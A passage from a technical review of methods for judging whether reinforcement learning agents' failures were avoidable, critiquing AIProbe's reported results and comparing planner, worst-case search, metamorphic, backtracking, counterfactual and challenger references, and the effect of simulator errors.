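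The methods had unequal testing budgets, with AIProbe running 10,000 tests per seed while the fuzzers ran for 12 hours per seed and generated far more. The fuzzers' totals for ACAS Xu, the navigation game and BipedalWalker also match those in the original CureFuzz paper, so they may come from that paper rather than from new runs. AIProbe did not always cover a wider range of configurations than the fuzzers. In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz covered about 140 times as large a share of the possible ground types as AIProbe did.

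A high failure count can come largely from impossible tasks. In AIProbe's own Lava tests, the standard agent never failed a solvable task. Most of the 213,585 failures that CureFuzz found there may therefore come from impossible tasks, so they are weak evidence of a fault in the agent.

The same problem affects tests written by a language model. In another experiment, Anand and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for 10,000 configurations in which the agent would probably fail. In Lava, the standard agent failed 8,793 of them, compared with 6,815 of AIProbe's. Impossible tasks are an easy way to make an agent fail, and GPT-4o may have written many of them. The researchers checked the tasks with their planner, but their results table does not separate agent errors from environment errors.

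### Counts that do not agree

The standard agents' failures appear in two of the paper's tables, one comparing AIProbe with the fuzzers and one comparing it with GPT-4o. AIProbe ran with 10 seeds for both, so the failure totals should match. Each total should also be at least the sum of the agent errors and environment errors, since an agent cannot complete an impossible task.

| Domain | Failures, fuzzer comparison | Failures, GPT-4o comparison | Agent errors plus environment errors |
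|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 483 | 288 |
| Navigation game | 139 | 139 | 146 |
| Flappy Bird | 7,992 | 1,238 | 1,201 |
| Lava | 6,815 | 6,815 | 6,815 |
| BipedalWalker | 7,880 | 7,880 | not available |

The totals agree for three domains but not for ACAS Xu or Flappy Bird. In ACAS Xu, one total is nine times the other. The smaller total, 54, cannot be a complete count, because AIProbe attributed 263 failures to the agent alone. The paper says the fuzzer comparison averages over "different base models", which might explain the difference, but it mentions only one standard agent per domain.

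The Flappy Bird discrepancy affects the comparison with the fuzzers. If the agent failed only 1,238 times, AIProbe cannot have found 7,277 unique failures, and it found fewer failures in total than either fuzzer. The smaller number may exclude most tasks where the search timed out, since it is close to the total of agent and environment errors on the other tasks. Anand and colleagues do not explain the difference.

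The Lava results also contain a discrepancy. With 6,815 impossible tasks and 2,138 agent errors, each defective agent should have failed 8,953 times. The GPT-4o comparison lists 6,815 failures for all of them, the same number as for the faultless agent. These inconsistencies do not affect the logic of the method, but they make the reported advantage over the fuzzers uncertain, especially in Flappy Bird.

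### What a failed search proves

A plan that works in the simulator proves that the task is solvable there, even if the planner found it by luck. A failed search proves that a task is impossible only if the search was exhaustive, and AIProbe's main search is not, because it samples sequences at random. The solvable lava grid has 3⁴ = 81 sequences of four actions, so a planner that tries ten at random has a (80/81)¹⁰, or about 88%, chance of missing the lucky one in the example. Other sequences can also make progress, so the planner may well succeed eventually, but running out of attempts does not show that the grid is blocked.

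The breadth-first search is supposed to settle such cases. Anand and colleagues ran both searches on 10,000 tasks per domain with a limit of 30 minutes per task:

| Domain | Search | Solved | Called impossible | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | AIProbe | 9,977 | 22 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu | Breadth-first | 9,975 | 3 | 22 |
| Navigation game | AIProbe | 9,939 | 34 | 27 |
| Navigation game | Breadth-first | 9,872 | 0 | 128 |
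| Flappy Bird | AIProbe | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |
| Flappy Bird | Breadth-first | 1,411 | 20 | 8,569 |
| Lava | AIProbe | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| Lava | Breadth-first | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that AIProbe's search does at least as well as breadth-first search, with fewer timeouts. This is true for finding plans, although in Flappy Bird it found them for only 61 more tasks. But AIProbe's search labeled 817 Flappy Bird tasks impossible, and breadth-first search, which is exhaustive, could establish this for only 20 within the time limit. At least 797 of AIProbe's labels are therefore unconfirmed. Some of those tasks may be impossible, but the table does not show how many. The same applies to all 34 tasks labeled impossible in the navigation game and at least 19 of the 22 in ACAS Xu.

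A follow-up breadth-first search with the same time limit could not have confirmed these verdicts. More time might help, but about 7,700 Flappy Bird searches still timed out in the main experiment, which allowed 90 minutes per task instead of 30.

Even the 20 confirmed cases may need some caution. Lava has a finite number of states, so breadth-first search can list them all. But the bird's height and speed are continuous, so a search may have to treat nearby states as the same or stop after a set number of moves. If it merges a state from which the bird can just reach the next gap with one from which it can't, it may classify a solvable task as impossible.

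By a strict standard, the two searches showed that at least 1,472 of the Flappy Bird tasks are solvable and about 20 are impossible. Roughly 8,500 remain undecided, including most of the tasks AIProbe would report as environment errors. Counting an undecided task as an environment error means overlooking a failure the agent might have avoided. Engineers could then redesign a safe environment and leave a faulty policy in place. Reporting the task as undecided is less convenient, but it shows where the planner needs more time or a better method.

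If the agent completes a task, its actions are a plan, so the task is possible even if the planner found no plan. In the main experiment, the standard Flappy Bird agent failed at most 7,992 of 10,000 tasks, so it had no recorded failure on at least 2,008. The planner solved 1,375 tasks, and the agent failed 268 of those. If a run without a recorded failure counts as a completed task, the agent completed at least 900 tasks for which the planner had no plan.

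Anand and colleagues looked for agent errors only on tasks the planner had solved, so they did not use the agent's results on the other tasks. Those results could also reveal tasks wrongly called impossible. In the navigation game, there were seven fewer failures in total than agent errors and environment errors combined. The agent may have completed a few tasks that AIProbe called impossible, although the difference is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs. Running several different agents on every task would provide more such checks with little extra work.

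Another solution is to confirm that a task is possible before testing the agent on it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) uses only critical driving situations that can be driven safely, so every incident in the simulator is a failure of the autopilot. *ProbeAgent* also validates each new test before giving it to the agent, and counts this validation toward the testing budget.

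Tests of this kind need no search after a failure, so the tester never has to deal with a timeout. But they can't reveal that a warehouse layout is impossible, because the tester has already removed every impossible case. They also leave out solvable situations for which nobody has found a solution, and a new agent may be most likely to fail in those.

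## Judging failures under chance, hidden information and limited computing

AIProbe's method depends on each action having exactly one result. When results depend on chance, a planner can find a way to succeed where the agent failed, even if the agent made the best possible decisions.

### Two doors and a coin

Suppose the warehouse robot must leave a room through one of two identical doors. The simulator tosses a fair coin to decide which door leads to the storage area and which leads to a stairwell, where the robot falls. The robot cannot see the result before it opens a door, so no policy can succeed in more than half of runs.

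A planner that can restore earlier states tries the left door. If the robot falls, the planner goes back, with the same seed and so the same coin toss, and takes the right door. It therefore finds a successful plan in every run. A tester who compares the planner with the robot run by run will report an agent error in half of the runs, although no agent could have done better.

The planner has an easier problem than the robot. Let W(π, r) be 1 if policy π succeeds under seed r and 0 if it fails. The planner chooses its actions separately for each seed, while the robot needs one policy for all seeds:

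average over r of [ max over π of W(π, r) ] = 1

max over π of [ average over r of W(π, r) ] = 1/2

Choosing after the toss can never give a worse average than choosing before it, so the mismatch always counts against the agent.

Drawing a new random seed after each restore does not stop the planner from benefiting from luck. If the simulator randomly decides whether a door is safe only when it opens, the planner can keep trying doors until one happens to be safe and then report that attempt as a plan.

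The mistake is worse when the coin is biased. If the left-hand door is safe in 90% of runs, the best policy is to always choose it. But for every failure of that policy, the planner's solution is to choose the right-hand door. Retraining the robot on these solutions could raise its failure rate from 10% to 90%.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, use separate terms for the two situations. A state is a "bug" if the policy is more likely to fail from there than the best possible policy would be. A run is a "seed-bug" if the policy fails under a given seed and another policy would have succeeded under the same seed. In the two-door task, every fall is a seed-bug, but the state in front of the doors is not a bug. The two definitions agree in a deterministic simulator. In other simulators, Eniser and colleagues treat a seed-bug as a practical approximation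 of a bug, because checking one seed is much faster than estimating a probability.

### Information the agent does not have

The same problem arises without any randomness during the run if the simulator's state contains facts the agent cannot observe. For example, a pallet may be in an aisle around a corner, where the robot cannot see it. The planner avoids that aisle because it has already tried it in the simulator, while the robot has no reason to prefer another. A fair reference has to make the same choice in any two situations that look the same to the agent.

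Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, built such a reference for software agents that store facts and act on them in later sessions. For example, an agent about to ship a parcel to an address it saved sixty days ago can check the address at some cost, send the parcel anyway or decline. The researchers created test cases by changing some of the facts after the agent had stored them. A correct address and an outdated one look identical until the agent checks, so the agent has to act the same way in both cases.

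They do have an oracle that knows the hidden changes, but they use it only to audit the test cases and to score how well the agent identifies the facts an action depends on. To judge decisions, they use a planner with the same information as the agent. It knows how likely each fact is to be wrong, and how expensive and reliable each check is. It then computes:

V(b, B) = min { cost of stopping now, min over checks q of [ λC(q) + average of V(b′, B − C(q)) ] }

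Here b is the current belief about the facts, B is the remaining budget for checks, C(q) is the cost of check q, and λ is the weight given to that cost. The belief after a check is b′, and the planner averages over the possible results because the actual result isn't available in advance. "Stopping" means either acting or declining.

The two-door task shows how this separates bad luck from bad decisions. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for falling, 4 for staying in the room, and 1 for using a camera that reveals the safe door. An agent that opens a door at random loses 5 points on average, 4 more than if it had used the camera. Those 4 points come from its decision. A planner that knows the result of the coin toss loses nothing, so the remaining point comes from not knowing the result, which no agent could avoid.

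Wang and colleagues compared two methods of choosing checks with this planner in 2,000 constructed cases. The average cost exceeded the planner's by 0.043 for a method that reconsidered after every result, and by 0.075 for one that chose its checks in advance. The planner allowed harmful actions in 1.7% of cases, while an agent that always checked everything did so in 0.55%. The planner minimises the combined cost of harm and checking, so it is the best reference only for that combination.

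This planner also relies on the agent's own estimates of which facts matter and how likely they are to be wrong. If those estimates are too optimistic, the agent and the planner will both take too many risks, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

### Safety in the worst case

Another approach ignores how likely each outcome is and requires the agent to be safe in all of them. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, describe each action by the set of states it may lead to, T(s, a), without probabilities. The tester specifies which states are failures, such as a car touching a wall. The value of a policy π is:

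- V^π(s) = 1 if s is a failure.
- V^π(s) = 0 if s is a goal.
- Otherwise, V^π(s) is the maximum of V^π(s′) over all s′ in T(s, π(s)).

Lower values are better here. A value of 1 means at least one possible run ends in failure. V*(s) is the lowest value any policy achieves. A state is safe if V*(s) = 0, which means some policy avoids failure whatever happens, and unsafe otherwise. A bug is again a state with an avoidable failure, which here means V^π(s) = 1 and V*(s) = 0.

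Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a car. If an object may hit the car whatever the car does, the danger is unavoidable and the state is not a bug. A state in which the policy accelerates towards a wall is a bug, because the policy could avoid the danger. But earlier states in the same run also count as bugs, including one where the car turned a corner 27 steps before, even though the turn itself may have been a good decision.

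To find the decision that caused the problem, they define a fault as an action taken in a safe state with at least one possible result that is unsafe. Here, the fault is the decision after which braking is no longer guaranteed to prevent a crash. Turning the corner is not a fault, because the car can still stop.

Any run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure must contain a fault, because at some point it crosses from safe to unsafe. However, a fault does not always lead to failure. In the two-door task, opening either door is a fault if the robot is allowed to stay in the room. If it has to open one, the state is already unsafe, and a fall is neither a bug nor the result of a fault.

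A safe policy may differ from the tested one in a single decision or in nearly all of them. Jain and colleagues therefore count the largest number of decisions in any one run on which the safe policy differs from the tested policy. A state is r-safe if some safe policy has at most r such differences. They compute this by charging 1 point for each difference and r + 1 points for a failure:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + max over s′ in T(s, a) of J(s′) ]

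The cost c(s, a) is 0 if a is the action the tested policy would take and 1 otherwise. J is r + 1 in a failure state and 0 in a goal state. A state is r-safe exactly when J(s) is at most r. With r = 2, a failure adds 3 to the total, so a total of 2 or less means no failure and at most two changed decisions.

A 1-safe bug may be easy to repair, because one different decision per run prevents the failure. Other bugs require an unlimited number of different decisions. Suppose a truck must not drive off either end of a road, but its policy always accelerates to the right. A safe policy that drives back and forth differs from the tested policy on every lap, so no finite r is large enough.

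### From unsafe runs to faults

The complete test has three steps:

1. A fuzzer runs the policy from a random start state. Where an action has several possible results, the fuzzer favours those that bring the agent closer to failure. For a truck at position 93 on a road from 0 to 100, the distance to failure is 7. If nearby states are tied, the fuzzer can look further ahead.
2. If the run ends in failure, a test oracle searches for a safe policy from the states along it. Each state that has one is a bug.
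3. The program works backwards through the run to find decisions that lead from a safe state to a possibly unsafe one. It stores its results as it goes, so it does not have to repeat the search for later states when it judges earlier ones.

Jain and colleagues tested neural networks on tasks such as stacking blocks, sliding puzzle tiles, balancing a pole and driving a truck whose brakes sometimes fail. They ran each version of the fuzzer 1,000 times per task. In most tasks with several possible outcomes, versions that chose outcomes to cause failure found many more unsafe runs than versions that chose them at random. No version found an unsafe run in block stacking.

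They then checked up to 1,000 states per task, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. Confirming that a state was a bug usually took a fraction of a second, because the search quickly found a loop in which the agent could stay safe forever. Such a loop counts even though the agent never reaches its goal, because the test covers only safety.

Limiting the search to one or two changed decisions did not make it faster overall, and it found far fewer bugs. The limited search cannot use a loop that contains a changed decision, because each pass through the loop counts as another change. Proving that a state was not 1-safe was almost always quicker than proving it unsafe, but such a state might still have been safe under a policy with more changes.

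The program found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly all of those runs had exactly one. In the other 14%, the run may have started in an unsafe state, or the search may not have finished. The researchers deliberately chose policies that were not safe for most tasks, so the 86% is not an estimate of how common faults are in trained policies.

This method also needs more than an ordinary simulator, because the search must cover every possible result of every action. Jain and colleagues specified these results in a formal description of each task. A simulator that produces one random result per call may never produce a rare one, so the search could wrongly classify a state as safe.

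### How long a safety search can take

TarjanSafe, the fastest method overall in these experiments, tries an action and follows each of its possible results in turn. If a result is unsafe, TarjanSafe tries another action, and if none is left, it marks the state unsafe. If a result is a state already on the current path, the agent would be in a loop, which TarjanSafe provisionally accepts as safe. It cannot yet record the states inside the loop as safe, because the state where the loop began may still turn out to be unsafe.

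Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, found that TarjanSafe can take exponential time. They constructed a task with d layers, in which each action may lead to either of two states in the next layer and the last layer leads back to the start. Nothing in the task is dangerous, but every state is part of a loop through the start, so TarjanSafe cannot record any of them as safe until it finishes, and it follows all 2ᵈ paths separately. With 50 layers, the task has only 102 states but about 1.1 quadrillion paths.

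They propose a method called iPI, short for improved policy iteration, which works in passes:

1. It starts with a preferred action for each state and follows all the results these actions may have, visiting each state at most once.
2. When an action leads to a state it knows to be unsafe, it switches to another action. If none is left, it marks the state unsafe.
3. If a pass meets no unsafe state, the current policy is safe. If the start state becomes unsafe, no safe policy exists. In any other case, it makes another pass.

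Every unsuccessful pass marks at least one more state unsafe, so a task with n states needs at most n passes. The total work grows no faster than b × m × n, where m is the number of available actions summed over all states and b is the largest number of outcomes an action can have. For the 50-layer task, this bound is 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808, apart from a constant factor.

Working backwards from all failure states has an even lower limit, b × m, but Schmalz and Jain found it unusable because it ran out of memory while listing those states. Some of their tasks describe a state with 80 whole numbers, each up to 70, so they have far too many failure states to store.

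On larger versions of the earlier tasks, iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally, and iPI solved almost all of them within a second. Schmalz and Jain then built a version of Flappy Bird in which the bird returns to the left side whenever it reaches the right, so that safe play is an endless loop. For safe states in this game, iPI's advantage grew exponentially. For unsafe states, the two methods did not differ significantly, because both could prove a state unsafe without following every path.

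### Worst cases and failure probabilities

A worst-case verdict does not depend on how likely a failure is, even when a faster algorithm computes it. Suppose the warehouse robot must take one of two ramps. It falls in one run in a million on the dry ramp and in one run in two on the wet ramp. No policy can rule out a fall, so under the worst-case definition the state is unsafe, and choosing the wet ramp is neither a bug nor a fault. The same choice is a bug under the definition that compares failure probabilities, because 0.5 is far above the achievable 0.000001.

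The worst-case approach can also be too strict. If the robot is allowed to stay at the counter, even taking the dry ramp counts as a fault, and a robot that never delivers anything passes. Jain and colleagues accept this because they want to test only safety, although the policies they test also learned to reach a goal.

Worst-case verdicts are useful when an engineer can list what may happen but cannot say how often, and they do not depend on the number of simulation runs. Comparing failure probabilities ranks risky choices more sensibly, but the ranking's accuracy depends on the simulator's probabilities and the number of runs. A tester could use the worst-case search to find suspicious decisions and then estimate how much risk each one adds.

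### Easier and harder versions of the same state

An exact search is often too slow, and many simulators do not list every possible outcome. Testers can use less computation if they only try to show that a failure was avoidable, rather than find the best policy.

Eniser and colleagues compare the policy's behavior in easier and harder versions of the same situation. If a simulated car crashes in light traffic but not when the tester adds another car, it could have avoided the crash by driving as it did in the heavier traffic. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, which means checking whether a program's results change as they should when its input changes in a known way.

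Let P^π be the policy's probability of failing and P* the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the policy does worse in the easier state, then:

P*(easier) ≤ P*(harder) ≤ P^π(harder) < P^π(easier)

The policy therefore fails more often than necessary in the easier state, so that state is a bug, and the tester can conclude this without knowing P*.

The argument holds only if the easier state is easier for every purpose. In the simulated highway that Eniser and colleagues used, other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so removing one cannot make the others more dangerous. If cars reacted to each other, removing a slow one could let a fast one catch up with the agent, so lighter traffic might be harder to drive in.

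The tests also covered a spacecraft landing on higher or lower ground and a two-legged robot walking on rougher or smoother ground. The method tried up to 500 changed versions of each state. On the highway, where an exact oracle was available, it found an average of 553 of 589 bugs and 71 of 80 seed-bugs. At least half of the spacecraft's failures were unavoidable.

A bug goes undetected if the policy also fails in every harder version of the state. Large changes make this more likely, so Eniser and colleagues change only one feature at a time. When the policy succeeds in the original state, they can also look for failures in easier versions. This revealed many more seed-bugs.

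When outcomes are random, the method can report bugs that don't exist. Eniser and colleagues estimate each failure probability from 50 runs and report a bug as soon as a harder version of a state has a lower estimate than the original. Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time from a state and from all its harder versions. If the original state shows the expected five failures in 50 runs, each harder version has a 43% chance of showing four or fewer. After ten comparisons, the method would almost certainly report a bug, although the true probabilities are equal. Eniser and colleagues describe their estimates as reasonable for the games they tested and leave stricter statistical methods to future work.

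### A reference run found by backtracking

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for one run that completes the task. The search tries an action, continues from the resulting state, and backtracks whenever it reaches a failure or runs out of new states. When it reaches the goal, the path left after backtracking is the reference run. The paper applies the method to agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros.

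The places where the search had to backtrack are also useful, because they show where a wrong move is dangerous. Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if every policy eventually fails from there with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad itself but has an action that may lead to a bad state. The tester replays the reference run up to a boundary state, or to a state slightly before or after it, and then lets the agent take over for a fixed number of steps. Since results may vary, the tester repeats each test and records how often the agent fails.

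A state in which the best policy fails 99% of the time is not bad by this definition, although Jain and colleagues would call it unsafe. In a deterministic simulator the two definitions agree, and the rest of the reference run proves that the agent could have avoided failure. When outcomes are random, the reference run may have succeeded by luck, like the planner that tries doors until one is safe.

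To avoid missing outcomes, the search repeats each action several times. If the rarest outcome has probability p, the number of repeats needed to see it at least once with confidence c is:

repeats = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and c = 90%, the formula gives 22 repeats. Tappler and colleagues describe this as 90% confidence of visiting every reachable state, but the formula covers only one outcome of one action. If the search has to find 100 such outcomes independently, 22 repeats per action will find them all only about 0.003% of the time. A 90% chance of finding them all requires 66 repeats per action.

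The search is worth the effort when a tester wants to examine several agents, because the same reference run works for all of them. But it covers only situations near that run, so it may miss failures by an agent that takes another route.

### Replacing the agent with a cautious driver

A tester can let another policy take over shortly before the crash instead of searching for a new route. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) did this with a rule-based driving program at simulated road junctions. The method would work equally well for a reinforcement learning agent, because it only requires the simulator to accept a different driver.

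After a collision, the simulator rewinds by the driver's minimum reaction time, and a cautious driver takes control. The other cars also choose their actions again, so they can respond if the cautious driver brakes. If the new run ends without a failure, the original crash was avoidable.

Always braking can cause a collision from behind, so Nishiyama and colleagues trained a function to estimate the probability of a failure after each possible action. The estimate assumes that a simple baseline policy drives from then on. The cautious driver always chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk. Even a baseline that acted at random produced a useful cautious driver.

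A low estimated risk alone does not prove that a crash was avoidable, because the estimate may be wrong. The tester can prove it by running the cautious driver in the simulator and seeing it avoid the crash. Nishiyama and colleagues assume a deterministic simulator, in which a badly trained driver will miss some avoidable crashes but cannot make an unavoidable one look avoidable. Any learned safety policy can serve as this kind of reference. If outcomes vary between runs, one success may be luck, so the tester has to compare failure rates over many runs.

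The short rewind also hides earlier mistakes. Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and the reaction time is one second. The cautious driver takes control 20 metres from the obstacle, but stopping at 7 m/s² takes 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres. Unless it can swerve, it will crash too, even if the original driver could easily have braked a second earlier. Nishiyama and colleagues keep the rewind short because going back further could change the whole situation. A tester could repeat the test with longer rewinds to find when the crash became unavoidable for the cautious driver.

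They also tried changing the tested driving program's settings, such as how widely it looks for other cars. If another setting avoids the crash, engineers get a possible repair along with the verdict. A neural network usually has no such settings.

### A challenger trained on the test logs

Delta, the method by He and colleagues, uses a challenger agent as its reference. It first runs CureFuzz for two hours of safety testing, trains the challenger on the resulting logs, and then spends another two hours looking for start states from which the challenger collects more reward than the original agent. Training the challenger took much less time than training the original agent because it required no interaction with the simulator.

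They compared three training methods on five control tasks. The best was BCQ, which keeps the challenger close to actions that appear in the logs. Its challengers found the following average numbers of cases per task:

| Task | Cases where the challenger earned more | Distinct regions of start states |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,649 |
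| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,508 |

These are shortfalls in reward, not safety failures. In MountainCar, each step subtracts one point from the reward, so a case is reported even if the agent could have reached the hilltop only one step earlier. The 3,752 cases come from only 58 regions of start states, so many are probably similar.

In Acrobot, the challenger's average reward was slightly lower than the agent's, though within the margin of error. The challenger still did better from thousands of start states. A reference can therefore be useful without being better on average, as long as it does better from some start states.

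The shortfalls had some connection with safety. After He and colleagues retrained the agents on the challenger's better runs, CureFuzz found 31% to 100% fewer safety failures than before, depending on the task.

For tasks with random outcomes, the challenger and the tested agent each run five times from the same start state. A one-sided Mann–Whitney test then compares each of the challenger's rewards with each of the agent's, which gives 25 pairs. If the two were equally good and there were no ties, all 252 ways of ordering the ten results would be equally likely. The challenger has the higher reward in at least 21 pairs in only 12 of these orderings. The probability of such a result by chance is therefore 12/252, or 4.8%, just below the 5% limit for reporting a bug.

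In tests by He and colleagues on Hopper with random wind added, Delta reported 88 bugs on average, compared with 32 for CureFuzz with the same challenger and statistical test. Some of these may be false alarms, because the limit on the false-alarm rate applies to each start state separately. Among 1,000 start states with no real difference, about 48 would be reported by chance. Repeating the test on the reported states with new seeds would remove most of these false alarms.

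The test also compares only the order of the rewards and ignores how much they differ. A challenger that usually scores slightly more but crashes in one run out of ten will not crash in 59% of five-run samples, so it can appear better than a safer agent. In the two-door task, however, this method avoids the planner's unfair advantage. The challenger learned from the agent's observations and cannot see the coin toss either, so it has no better way to choose a door.

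### What each reference can prove

The table compares the references by what a tester needs to use them. The last column covers only positive verdicts, meaning findings that the agent could have done better. Any proof applies to the simulated task.

| Reference | Access needed | Cost | Is a positive verdict a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that replays the seed | State restore and fixed seeds | One search per failure | Only if outcomes are deterministic and the agent can observe what it needs |
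| Planner limited to the agent's information | Probabilities of hidden facts and of what the agent will observe | Search over beliefs, often expensive | Yes, on average, if those probabilities are right |
| Worst-case search (TarjanSafe, iPI) | Every possible result of every action | Usually under a second in the published tests; exponential at worst for TarjanSafe | Yes, if the list of results is complete |
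| Easier and harder states | Editing states and setting seeds | Up to 500 comparisons per state | Yes in a deterministic simulator, if the harder state really is harder; otherwise evidence |
| Backtracking search | Returning to visited states and sampling actions | One search per task, reusable for other agents | Yes in a deterministic simulator; otherwise the run may have been lucky |
| Cautious driver | State restore and a replaceable driver | Training once, then one rerun per crash | Yes in a deterministic simulator; otherwise evidence |
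| Challenger (Delta) | Test logs with rewards, and a choice of start states | Training once, then 2 runs per start state, or 10 with random outcomes | Yes for reward in a deterministic simulator; otherwise statistical evidence |

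## How errors in the simulator change a test's verdict

Suppose the warehouse robot fails to deliver its package in both the simulator and the real building, and the planner gives the right answer about whether the simulated task can be done, which a failed search often does not. The verdict can still be wrong, because a plan may exist in the simulator but not in the building, or vice versa.

| | A safe plan exists in reality | No safe plan exists in reality |
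|---|---|---|
| **A safe plan exists in the simulator** | Agent error: correct | Agent error: wrong, because no robot could have succeeded |
| **No safe plan exists in the simulator** | Environment error: wrong, because a better policy would have succeeded | Environment error: correct |

If a plan is safe only because the simulator gets the physics wrong, the test wrongly marks the agent at fault. Suppose a barrier 9.9 cm thick closes the only aisle. To save computation, the simulator treats the robot as a single point and checks for collisions only at the end of each 0.05-second step. At 2 m/s, the point moves 10 cm per step. If one check falls just in front of the barrier and the next just behind it, the simulator detects no collision. The planner then reports a safe plan that goes through the barrier, and the test marks the robot at fault for not getting past it, although no robot could.

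If the simulator is missing a route that exists in reality, the test can wrongly attribute the agent's failure to the environment. Suppose a curtain of plastic strips hangs across the only open aisle. A real robot can push through it, but the simulator represents it as a wall, so the planner finds no route and the test reports an environment error. Because the robot was trained in the same simulator, it turns away from the real curtain too. Retraining could fix this, but an owner who relies on the verdict would rebuild the aisle instead.

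Errors that wrongly blame the agent are easier to discover than errors that wrongly excuse it. When the test blames the agent, the planner has produced a list of moves, so someone can walk that route and find the barrier missing from the simulator. If the planner wrongly finds no safe route, there is no plan to try out.

The planner's plan can be useless even when the verdict is correct. If a longer route leads around the barrier, the robot is still at fault, but training it on the planner's moves will teach it to drive at barriers.

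### Errors that the agent and the planner share

Comparing the agent with the planner cannot reveal an error in the simulator they share. The test compares the agent's value, V^π, with the optimal value, V*, and computes both under the simulator's transition function, p̂, rather than the real one, p. If the same simulator represents two warehouses, one with a plastic curtain and one with a solid wall, both get the same verdict, although the simulator can be accurate for only one of them. Running more tests in the simulator or using a better planner does not help, because neither adds information about p.

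If the robot also drives through the barrier in the simulator, it passes the test, and AIProbe would report no error at all.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of test oracles, which it calls evaluation oracles. The paper surveys 163 works on models that learn to predict what follows an action. According to the survey, a detailed simulator lets testers see what would have happened under different choices, but its physics and simulated people may leave out the same things as the system under test. This overlap can be especially large if the agent and the evaluator learned from the same data.

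Other oracles have different gaps. Measurements on real machines are direct but expensive, and they capture few rare hazards. Written safety rules are easy to audit but cover only the hazards their writers included, and human judges disagree. The survey recommends that testers name their oracle and list the aspects of reality it leaves out. For a planner test, the list might include tyre grip and pedestrians who step sideways off a kerb.

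### Why a stronger search finds more simulator errors

In the barrier example, the robot gets through only if its position lines up with the collision checks to within a millimetre. From a random starting position, this happens in 1% of approaches. A planner that tries 500 random approaches finds at least one that works with probability:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The planner needs only one successful plan, so a simulator error that ordinary runs would rarely reveal can decide the test's verdict. A more thorough search misses fewer plans that would work in reality, but it also finds more that work only because of simulator errors.

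The same thing happens when the simulator merely overrates some routes. If many routes are equally good in reality, a planner that maximises value will choose the one the simulator overrates most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this model exploitation. They distinguish it from meeting an unfamiliar state, because the search selects the errors that favour its plan.

Training is also a search, and it has turned up simulator errors in practice. The simulated cars that Sisask and colleagues trained took bends at impossible speeds, and some drove around the red-light line. A planner looking for the fastest route in that simulator could have done both.

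Learned simulators have the same problem, especially where they had little training data. The survey cites MOPO, a method that trains a policy on recorded data and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the learned simulator is uncertain, which discourages the policy from entering those regions. But COMBO, which the survey also cites, reports cases where unreliable uncertainty estimates impaired performance.

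A test can still give the wrong verdict after engineers have checked the simulator against logs of normal driving. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error bound for a simulator whose accuracy engineers have measured on data from one policy. If they use the simulator to evaluate another policy, the bound has an extra term for how much the two policies differ. A planner looks for moves that the robot did not make, so a simulator that is accurate on the robot's own logs may be inaccurate on the planner's route.

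### How small errors add up

If engineers can bound the simulator's error at each step, they can also bound its effect on the failure rate. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the simulated and real distributions of next states. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For example, if a move drains the battery with probability 0.20 in the simulator and 0.21 in reality, the distance is at least 0.01.

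Suppose a robot that has failed stays in a failed state, so that its state after H steps shows whether it has failed. At every step, the simulated and real distributions agree on at least 1 − ε of the probability. After H steps they still agree on at least (1 − ε)ᴴ, and only the rest can change the failure rate:

|p_real − p_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

Lobel and Parr (2024) derive this overlap in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simpler limit Hε is close to it when Hε is small, but in long runs Hε exceeds 1 and no longer constrains a probability.

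For H = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, Hε is 0.1. If the simulated failure rate is 0.001, the real rate could therefore be about 0.1, which is 100 times as high. Under the sharper limit, the real rate could be at most 0.096.

Lobel and Parr also construct a two-state example that reaches the sharper limit. In warehouse terms, the simulated robot never falls down the stairs, while the real one falls with probability 0.0001 at every step and cannot get back up. Over 1,000 steps, the real robot falls in 9.5% of runs.

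This is a worst case because every error pushes towards failure and the robot can never recover. Errors often partly cancel, or the robot corrects them. If its real wheels pull slightly to the left, its camera may show the drift and it can steer back. A simulator can also make a task harder than it really is, in which case the real failure rate is lower than the simulated one.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a bound that can be tighter because it averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. Suppose the simulator is exact on straight aisles and off by 0.0001 only at corners, where the robot spends 50 of its 1,000 steps. The failure rate can then be off by at most 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005, so the real rate is at most 0.006. But the bound still grows with the number of steps. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective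 Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), further improvement has to come from how engineers train the simulator, not from a finer analysis of the same errors.

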